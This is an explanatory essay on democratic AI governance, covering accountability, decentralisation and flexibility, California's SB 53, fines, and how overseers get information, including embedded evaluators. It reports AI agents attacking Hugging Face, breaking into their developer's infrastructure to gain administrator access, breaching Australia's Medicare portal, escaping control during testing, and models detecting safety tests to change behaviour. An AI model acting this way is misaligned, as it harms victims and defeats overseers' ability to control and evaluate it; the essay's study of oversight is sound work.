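# Democratic principles for AI governance: accountability, decentralisation and institutional flexibility

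## The three principles and the institutions that govern AI today

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, company policies and international agreements that people use to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers (companies or other organisations that train AI models) decide how these models should behave and when to release them, and those decisions affect many people who had no say in them.

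People who want that power to be answerable to the public tend to ask for some mix of accountability, decentralisation and institutional flexibility. Accountability means that decision-makers must explain themselves to someone who can act on the explanation. Decentralisation means that no single body holds all the authority or all the technology. Institutional flexibility means that the rules can change as the technology does. Each term has a loose everyday meaning and a stricter one, and people designing institutions need the stricter one.

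### What makes governance democratic

"Democracy" is an even looser term, so a minimal definition helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines it as a method of collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage. A decision is collective if it is meant to bind every member of the group, which can be a firm or a global organisation as well as a country. For example, if a company let a representative panel of users settle one rule for its chatbot, and then followed the panel's decision, that decision would meet the definition. The equality can be shallow, as with one vote each in a parliamentary election, or it can extend to the deliberation and coalition-building before the vote. The definition leaves open whether democracy is desirable in a particular setting.

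That last question is a live one for a subject as technical as AI. Plato's complaint was that democracy undermines the expertise that good government needs. The best-known reply on the same ground is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose $n$ voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is sincere, decides independently of the others and is right with probability $p > 1/2$. The probability that a majority picks the correct option is then

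$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 percent of the time. (The Encyclopedia prints 99.97 percent, which is too high for those numbers.)

The theorem is mathematically sound, but its assumptions rarely hold. Voters influence one another, and some groups have information that others lack. The second problem is severe for frontier models because developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for deciding a model's safety by referendum. John Dewey's argument, which the Encyclopedia also reports, is stronger here. He held that experts may know how to solve a problem but need the public to tell them what is wrong.

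In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) apply the same thin definition to AI. They count an AI system as democratic if democratic processes substantively influenced or directly controlled its development, governance and alignment (the fitting of its behaviour to chosen goals and values). They concede that democracy usually comes with human rights, the rule of law and checks and balances, which the thin definition leaves out. An elected government would still satisfy that definition if nobody could question it between elections, it held every power itself and it could never amend a bad law. The three principles restore some of what the definition omits.

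### Accountability: information, debate, consequences

In political talk, accountability often means little more than good behaviour by the powerful. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a definition that an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a legislature, a regulator or a public panel. Bovens was writing about European Union officials and agencies, but the definition applies equally well to a company.

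The relationship has three stages. First, the actor has to tell the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, why. The forum can then question the actor and challenge whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine or a veto, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices can only expose problems and recommend changes, and they rely on a parliament to apply pressure.

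Scholars disagree about whether the last stage is essential. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. For example, an AI developer that voluntarily publishes a safety report on its new model has completed only part of the first stage. It had no obligation to publish, addressed nobody in particular, and can ignore any questions. All three stages are present if a regulator can demand the report, question the people who wrote it and block the release.

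The definition also excludes transparency and participation, which often pass for accountability. Transparency gives a forum information to examine, but it does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Participation lets people contribute their views before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. This distinction blurs a little in practice, since an actor who expects hard questions will often adjust its plans in advance. Official AI documents can define accountability more vaguely. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from an EU assessment list for trustworthy AI, which describes accountability as responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, together with an ability to explain one's reasons. The list also calls for third-party audits and redress, but its core definition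 names no forum, so a developer could satisfy it without explaining itself to anyone in particular.

### Decentralisation in two senses

People who call for decentralised AI can mean two different things. One is decentralised rule-making, in which several bodies share the authority to regulate and each can act independently. The other is decentralised control of the technology, in which several, perhaps very many, parties can run and change capable models.

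The Harvard Law Review chapter *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) covers both senses of decentralisation. It describes open-source AI, where a developer publishes a system's components for anyone to use and modify, as a way of dispersing power over the technology. It also proposes co-governance, which gives ordinary people part of the decision-making authority over AI policy. Either can exist without the other. Co-governance could apply to a closed model that never leaves its developer's servers, and a single world regulator could in principle license thousands of independently controlled models. Ovadya and colleagues similarly distinguish democratic decision-making from "democratization", which in the AI industry often just means open access.

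The dangers also differ in how reversible they are. Overlapping regulators can contradict one another or leave gaps, but legislators can fix that later. Aviv Ovadya points out in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) that nobody can "unrelease" a system once it is public, so a single actor's decision to release one openly could permanently affect the whole planet.

Polycentric governance, the standard concept for decentralised rule-making, is an arrangement in which several independent centres of decision overlap and adjust to one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many separate public and private agencies supplied services such as water and policing. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge the agencies. The three replied that formal independence alone doesn't show how agencies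 work in practice. Separate agencies form a system to the extent that they take each other into account, contract and cooperate, or have somewhere to take their disputes, and whether they do so has to be established by evidence.

In studies of American police departments in the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. The efficient areas decentralised only some services. Many departments worked well for services delivered directly to residents, while a small number of producers did better at radio communication and crime laboratories.

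It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Part of the explanation was that dissatisfied residents could move to the next town. People can't avoid a model that is available worldwide by moving, although a developer may well be able to relocate to escape a strict regulator. The finding about laboratories probably applies better to AI, because testing a frontier model takes scarce expertise that few regulators could maintain alone.

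### Flexibility and the Collingridge dilemma

Institutional flexibility is an institution's ability to revise its rules, tools or mandate through a set procedure as evidence changes. A regulator that quickly drops a requirement after a phone call from a company is not being flexible in this sense, because it has not followed a set procedure.

The main reason for wanting institutional flexibility is a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and many people have an interest in keeping it as it is.

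Collingridge's answer to this problem, as Genus and Stirling recount, was to look for decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones, which sacrifices economies of scale. For frontier AI that loss is large, because scale is a large part of what makes the models capable, and competing developers are unlikely to accept it voluntarily. If the technology will not stay small and reversible, correcting mistakes depends more on the rules.

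Some new technologies have been governed well, which the dilemma, taken literally, implies is impossible. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the tension as real but variable, and distinguishes regulators' knowledge of a risk from their capacity to act on it. Regulators have poor knowledge of the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power, because severe accidents are rare and have tangled causes. The article still counts both as successes because competent organisations run the systems and engineers can build in layers of redundancy. It defends this verdict at length, including in light of Chernobyl. Its hard cases are newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined.

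General-purpose AI fits that second group uncomfortably well. Frontier development still looks a bit more like nuclear power in terms of the capacity to act, with few developers and very large facilities. That advantage lasts only while control of the technology stays concentrated.

### Who governs advanced AI in December 2026

Six kinds of body share the work:

- Developers decide what their models may do, how to test them and when to release them, largely under safety policies that they write and can rewrite themselves.
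- The US federal executive tests models through a centre in the Commerce Department and relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing new ones before release, while several bills on frontier AI wait in Congress.
- US states fill part of the gap that Congress has left, as California does by requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- The European Union has the AI Act, in force since August 2024, which, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, binds companies directly, including foreign ones whose systems affect people in the EU.
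- China's central government requires companies to register many public generative-AI services and put them through a security assessment, under rules that took effect in August 2023.
- The UN and other international bodies mostly issue recommendations, and although the Council of Europe has drafted a treaty that would bind its parties, Golpayegani and colleagues found that no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026.

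The EU's legal regime, the strongest of these, is changing. *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp turn in EU policy since 2025, with the European Commission cutting back digital rules through "Omnibus" packages of amendments in the name of competitiveness.

The American testing centre has changed even faster. Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, and CAISI was renamed to match. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, describes it on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government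 for testing and joint research. That sounds more like a service to developers than a forum in Bovens's sense.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research and had staff reporting to the White House. However, NIST is still taking public comments, until 22 February 2027, on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives someone attempting a task.

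Although many bodies make rules for AI, only a few hold the technology. Ojanen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the data and computing power needed for training, which hardly anyone outside the largest companies can afford. It is less clear whether the rule-makers form a polycentric system. They do adjust to one another to some extent. The G20's AI principles follow those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and companies abroad often adopt EU rules to keep their access to the EU market. But the six kinds of body still lack an agreed place to take disputes.

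### Why a designer wants all three, and what each costs

Suppose a developer releases a model, and three weeks later outside researchers discover that it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. A regulator that can revise its rules overnight can order the developer to withdraw the model by morning. But if that regulator answers to no court or legislature, it can use the same power against a company whose chief executive has annoyed a minister. And if it is the only body with authority, nobody else can step in when it misses a danger. Adding court review and giving a second agency a say can guard against these problems, but the order then takes a week. If the developer had let anyone download the model in order to spread control, no order could recall the copies.

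Ovadya calls the two extremes "autocratic centralization" and "ungovernable decentralization", and wants a democratic combination of centralised and decentralised power instead. He reserves global agreements for matters that significantly affect everyone, but otherwise writes much more about how the public might deliberate than about the harder question of which powers belong where.

Bovens found similar conflicts within accountability itself. Accountability is meant to let citizens control officials, prevent concentrations of power and make agencies learn from their mistakes, but an arrangement that serves one of these aims well can serve another badly. Judges who strike down a law check the government's power, but they also overrule elected representatives. Very strict control can make an agency so focused on following rules that it stops learning, and an AI regulator like this would keep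 enforcing outdated tests.

The choices constrain one another, so the order in which a designer makes them matters. The designer first decides who answers to whom, then what the overseers can see and check, since overseers without evidence can only guess. The next step is to protect a regulator with real powers from the industry it oversees and the politicians who fund it. Only then does it make sense to divide authority among states, nations and international bodies, decide how widely to spread control of the most capable systems, and settle the public's role. Procedures for revising the rules come next, followed by emergency powers and their limits, because emergency powers are exceptions to everything already settled. If the principles still conflict, the designer needs to choose deliberately which one gives way.

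## Deciding who answers to whom

To build an accountability chain, a designer first lists everyone who holds power over AI. The list should include the developer that trains a model, the evaluator who tests it, the regulator who acts on the results, and the minister (in the United States, a governor or cabinet secretary) who can overrule or dismiss the regulator. Each of them needs a specific forum to answer to, such as a particular court, legislative committee or citizens' panel. "The public" is too vague, because the public as a whole can't question anyone.

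The designer then checks each pair against the three tests in Bovens's definition: whether the forum gets information, whether it can question the actor, and whether it can impose consequences or get another body to do so. If a pair fails any test, the actor is not accountable to that forum. Testing each pair separately helps because a strict regulator at one end of a chain can distract from an evaluator at the other end who answers only to the company that pays for the evaluation. The forums must also be accountable, so the chain should continue upwards until it reaches people whom voters can remove or courts can overrule.

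### SB 53, clause by clause

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good test of the procedure because it is short and has been in force since January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

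The Act is strongest on the information it requires from developers. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" it chooses. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text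 for five years.

Two further clauses give the government information that a developer might prefer to keep to itself. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks can take their concerns to the Attorney General. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

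The Act is much weaker on questioning. The Office must review developers' incident reports and can pass them to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but no clause lets it summon a developer, demand more documents or inspect anything. Outsiders can't easily question developers instead, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and nobody can use the Act to block or withdraw a model. Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

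A committee of the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the bill, which it judged much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The map of the resulting chain looks like this:

| Who answers | To whom | Information | Questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | No power in the Act | None of its own |
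| Large developer | Attorney General | Published documents, employees' reports | Subpoenas under other laws | Suit for up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| Smaller frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports | No power in the Act | No fine in the Act |
| Outside evaluator | The developer that hires it | Set by contract | Set by contract | Loss of the contract |
| Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor | Yearly anonymised report from 2027 | Hearings | Budget cuts, new laws, dismissals |
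| Attorney General | Courts and voters | Court filings, yearly report on employees' disclosures | Judges, election opponents | A lost case or election |

Accountability is weakest in the rows for the evaluator and the smaller developer. The Act puts no duties on evaluators, and a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under the Act.

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that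 the incident triggered none of California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and damage from a cyberattack counts only if it is catastrophic. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether a breakout meets that description is debatable, and the developer decides first. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under European law. OpenAI, which originally opposed SB 53, has since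 asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, and the caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He still has to prove his case, but his questioning has so far depended on powers that SB 53 did not create. A regulator without them would have had to wait for OpenAI to volunteer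 answers.

### Scoring six arrangements

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used the same kind of analysis to compare six systems of oversight on six dimensions. Corrigibility here means that outsiders have the authority to correct or halt an AI system, non-domination means that affected people can contest decisions about them, and subsidiarity means that each decision is made at the lowest level able to handle it. The other three are legitimacy (reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept), accountability in Bovens's sense, and resilience under stress.

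Rost uses four ratings. "Strong" means working institutions meet the requirement, "adequate" means there are minor gaps, "strained" means there are deficiencies that need reform, and "failing" means no working mechanism exists. He ordered the cases by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, except for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. He included it because people often propose it as a model for AI.

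| Dimension | Sentencing algorithms in US courts | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
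| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does best overall. It reviews devices before sale, keeps a database of reported harms and can order recalls. Its main weakness is that after approval it relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems with their own devices.

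Rost concludes that secrecy becomes a different kind of problem as AI becomes more capable. A sentencing algorithm is opaque because its owner claims a trade secret, and a court or legislature could fix that by forcing disclosure. But frontier models can recognise a safety test with close to 80 percent accuracy and adjust their behaviour, so even full access may not tell an evaluator what a model will do in use. Rost also concludes that legitimacy and non-domination suffer more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which better institutions can improve. The evidence for this is thin, because non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six cases and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience.

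Rost acknowledges several weaknesses. He devised the framework and made every rating himself, and he considers three of the ratings borderline. The most capable systems also have the weakest institutions, so six cases can't separate the effects of capability and institutional strength. Without the voluntary commitments and the IAEA, the number of strained or failing ratings shows little trend as capability rises, going from 3 to 1 to 3 to 4.

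The mapping procedure also shows that the accountability ratings don't assess the same kind of actor in each case. The FDA's rating depends largely on whether manufacturers answer to the FDA, while the UK institute's "adequate" depends on the institute's published reports and Parliament's scrutiny of it. If the actor were instead the developers whose models the institute tests, the rating would probably be "failing" by Rost's criteria, since the institute can't compel them to disclose anything or stop a release. The voluntary commitments have the opposite problem, because their accountability rating leaves out SB 53's penalties for developers that break their published frameworks. The scores are a useful checklist, but a designer should rate each accountability link separately.

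### Patrols and alarms

A forum can look for violations itself or wait for others to report them. In a 1984 article on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In a fire alarm system, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly come to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct that nobody objects to and still miss violations outside the sample.

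SB 53 relies almost entirely on alarms, and some of them work. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the Act by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can make that kind of complaint, because the public can read the promise and check whether the assessments were published.

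Outsiders can't raise the alarm about problems they can't see. Hugging Face could report the July attack because it was the victim. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, which no outsider could have noticed. Only employees are in a position to report risks inside a lab, and they have careers to think about and may not recognise the danger.

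Alarms also favour people who are already organised. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public can contest decisions about AI only if people can organise, power is separated and independent information is available. Public-interest groups often lack money and technical expertise, and a system's design can hide that many people have suffered the same harm. Someone who loses a job because of a biased screening tool may never find out that thousands of others did too.

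Patrols are therefore worth their cost for dangerous capabilities and for the internal use of powerful models, where the first alarm might come too late. But they are expensive. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about 10 million dollars a year, compared with the 2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. Auditors and assessors who work inside the labs could do some of the patrolling. For harms that users can see, complaints are cheaper and probably catch more, provided that somebody has to answer them. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A deadline for a written reply to each credible complaint would close this small gap.

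### Choosing consequences, and checking their size

Fines are the simplest consequence, and their size is easy to compare with a company's revenue. In its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of 17 billion dollars, or about 185 million a day. A fine of 1 million dollars a day would be about 0.5 percent of that.

Suppose that breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, brings a company an extra $g$ dollars a day. Let $F$ be the daily fine and $q$ the probability that the state detects the breach, sues and wins. If the company cares only about money, the breach pays whenever

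$$g > qF.$$

If a fine of 1 million dollars a day has a 50 percent chance of being enforced, a breach is profitable on average if it brings in more than 500,000 dollars a day, or about 0.27 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. To deter a breach worth 5 percent of revenue at the same odds, the fine would have to be about 18.5 million dollars a day.

The figure of 1 million dollars a day comes from the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that members of Congress released in mid-2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft treats each day of a breach as a separate violation. SB 53 has no daily rate. Its maximum penalty for one violation equals less than eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, though a prosecutor may be able to count several violations in one episode. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow penalties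 of up to 3 million dollars for repeat violations, or about 23 minutes of that revenue.

This calculation is crude, because revenue is not profit and a company that is sued can lose customers and investors as well as the fine. It still suggests that a fixed fine is a poor deterrent in an industry growing this fast, because the fine shrinks every quarter relative to the companies' revenue. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by capping fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of 17 billion dollars a quarter, the cap would be about 2 billion dollars.

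Liability makes a developer pay in proportion to the harm it causes. Kornbluh, who argues for tougher regulation, describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with steeper penalties for wilful violations. But liability needs an identifiable victim who can prove what caused the injury. Courts also can't collect more than a company owns, so liability deters least against catastrophes large enough to bankrupt the developer. Fines for breaking safety rules can apply before anyone is hurt, and lawmakers can connect the two by letting courts treat a breach of those rules as evidence of negligence.

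The designer also has to decide who can bring a case. The National Law Review notes that SB 53 gives private citizens no right to sue over noncompliance, so a complaint like the Midas Project's leads to no enforcement unless the Attorney General takes it up. Kornbluh proposes citizen suits, which US environmental laws already allow, so that the rules can still be enforced when officials lose interest. But private plaintiffs may choose cases for publicity or a quick settlement, and in US federal courts they must show a concrete injury, which is hard when the violation is a missing document.

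Having state attorneys general enforce federal rules, which Kornbluh also favours, looks like the better default. They have investigators and subpoena powers, and with fifty of them no single official can shelve a case. Most are also elected, which makes them answerable to voters but may tempt them to go after unpopular companies. Whoever brings the case should be able to ask a court for an injunction, because an order to stop using a model is harder for a company to treat as a business expense than a small fine.

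### When nobody answers, and when forums disagree

A chain of accountability can pass every test on paper and still fail when many officials shape a policy, because it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". He wanted to judge individuals by what they had done and could have foreseen, because he didn't think that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole group equally, solved the problem.

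In Rost's sentencing example, a private company builds the algorithm, a state adopts it and a judge consults the score. If the score is wrong, neither the company nor the state has to explain the error in any regular forum. A frontier model can involve more parties, including a developer, a cloud provider, an outside evaluator, a business that builds a product on the model and a user who types the instruction.

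People can recognise the problem when each party's explanation refers to somebody else's job, when incident reviewers blame "the process" without saying who could have changed it, or when nobody can name the person who approved a release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but not to name the person who approves a release. British banking regulation comes closer, requiring banks to assign senior managers personal responsibility for particular functions. An AI law could likewise require one named executive to sign each release decision, while leaving the other contributors responsible for their own parts. The company's board could then question that executive, though the board itself would still need to answer to an outside body.

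Too many forums can cause the opposite failure. In 2005 Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, argued that ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, suffered from "multiple accountabilities disorder". People used "accountability" to mean different things, such as obeying a controlling authority, following rules or responding to users' wishes. ICANN tried to satisfy all these expectations and risked satisfying nobody. An organisation in this position tends to change its priorities with each new complaint. It may also answer one forum's criticism by pointing to another forum's demands.

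Demands can differ without conflicting. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York and Illinois set 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy all three by meeting the shorter deadline. Demands conflict when obeying one forum means disobeying another, as when a state requires a developer to publish information that a federal contract requires it to keep secret. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's, so a developer can file one report for both governments.

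Because California's rules give way to the terms of federal contracts, the federal government can weaken the state's oversight without passing a law. A safer clause would suspend only the duty that conflicts with the contract and require the developer to identify that duty to the state, so that the state could challenge the claimed conflict in court.

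## Getting information that overseers can check

An overseer can have authority over a developer and still be unable to judge its conduct, as California's attorney general says happened with his subpoenas to OpenAI. Anyone designing oversight therefore has to work out how evidence gets from the developer to the overseer and who could change it on the way.

Overseers can get information through seven main channels. The last column of the table matters because a broken channel can make an unsafe company look safe from outside.

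| Channel | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker sees | Who can cut the findings | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety report | There is no checker; the developer writes it | What the developer prints | Developer | A later leak or review contradicts it |
| Incident report | There is no checker; the developer files it | The developer's account of one event | Developer | The victim or the press finds out first |
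| Whistleblower | An employee volunteers, unpaid | Whatever the job exposes | The employee, for fear of dismissal | Silence |
| Audit bought by the developer | Developer does both | What the contract allows | Developer, often with a veto | Serious incidents follow clean audits |
| Licensed verification organisation | Developer picks from a government list and pays | What the licence requires | Depends on the licence | Developers flock to the most lenient verifier |
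| Assessor embedded in the company | Developer chooses; payment varies | Internal systems, within agreed limits | Developer, for confidential material | Heavy redactions, refused requests, ever milder reports |
| Government tester | Government does both | In the US and UK, what developers volunteer | Government | Testing or publication stops |

### What developers report about themselves

Safety reports take little effort to publish, and anyone can compare them with what the company later does. But the developer chooses the wording. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with a private version of the same report. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a speed-up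 of more than two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The public sentence was compatible with the private estimate but left out doubts that a regulator would want to know about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion.

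Incident reports depend even more on the developer, because outsiders may not know that an incident has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

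The breach happened in June and the news arrived in September, so at least 63 days passed, about four times California's limit for incident reports. A Californian deadline would probably not have helped, though, because SB 53 covers few cyber incidents short of a catastrophe and its reports go to the Californian government rather than the Australian one.

The right remedy depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it knew in June, a legal duty to notify the victim within days would have prevented the delay. If it found out much later, a deadline that starts at discovery would also have started late, and the fault lay in how the company monitored its agents, as with the Hugging Face attack. An incident law therefore needs to require companies to notify whoever was harmed, at home or abroad, and to keep logs so that an inspector can check when they could have known.

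Employees can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers AI safety as well as ordinary misconduct, has a section on reporting outside the company, and forbids retaliation against people who speak up in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for developers to publish such policies and had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version.

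A company can still rewrite its own policy, and a regulator that receives no complaints can't tell whether staff have no concerns or are afraid to report them. Whistleblowers work best as a check on other sources of information, because an employee who knows that a published report is misleading can tell the regulator which part to examine.

### From bought audits to embedded assessors

Outside testers used to work under contract, examining a model that was nearly ready for release. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that way in June. It had access to the final model, to a version without the usual safety restrictions, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential material, and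 it changed no conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo, a safety lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, also says that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model can't see whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to supply the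 embedded evaluators, but the Hugging Face example supports it.

Anthropic went furthest in this direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The fullest account of the terms is in the Japanese press, by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*:

- **Access.** Six METR employees get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.
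- **Exclusions.** They do not see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of model architecture. Anthropic regards architecture as easy to leak and rarely relevant to risk, and may approve exceptions.
- **Separation.** An enforceable contract binds the six, and METR walls them off from its other staff.
- **Publication.** Anthropic can't veto a report. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR can publish its opinion of a redaction and describe the access it really had.

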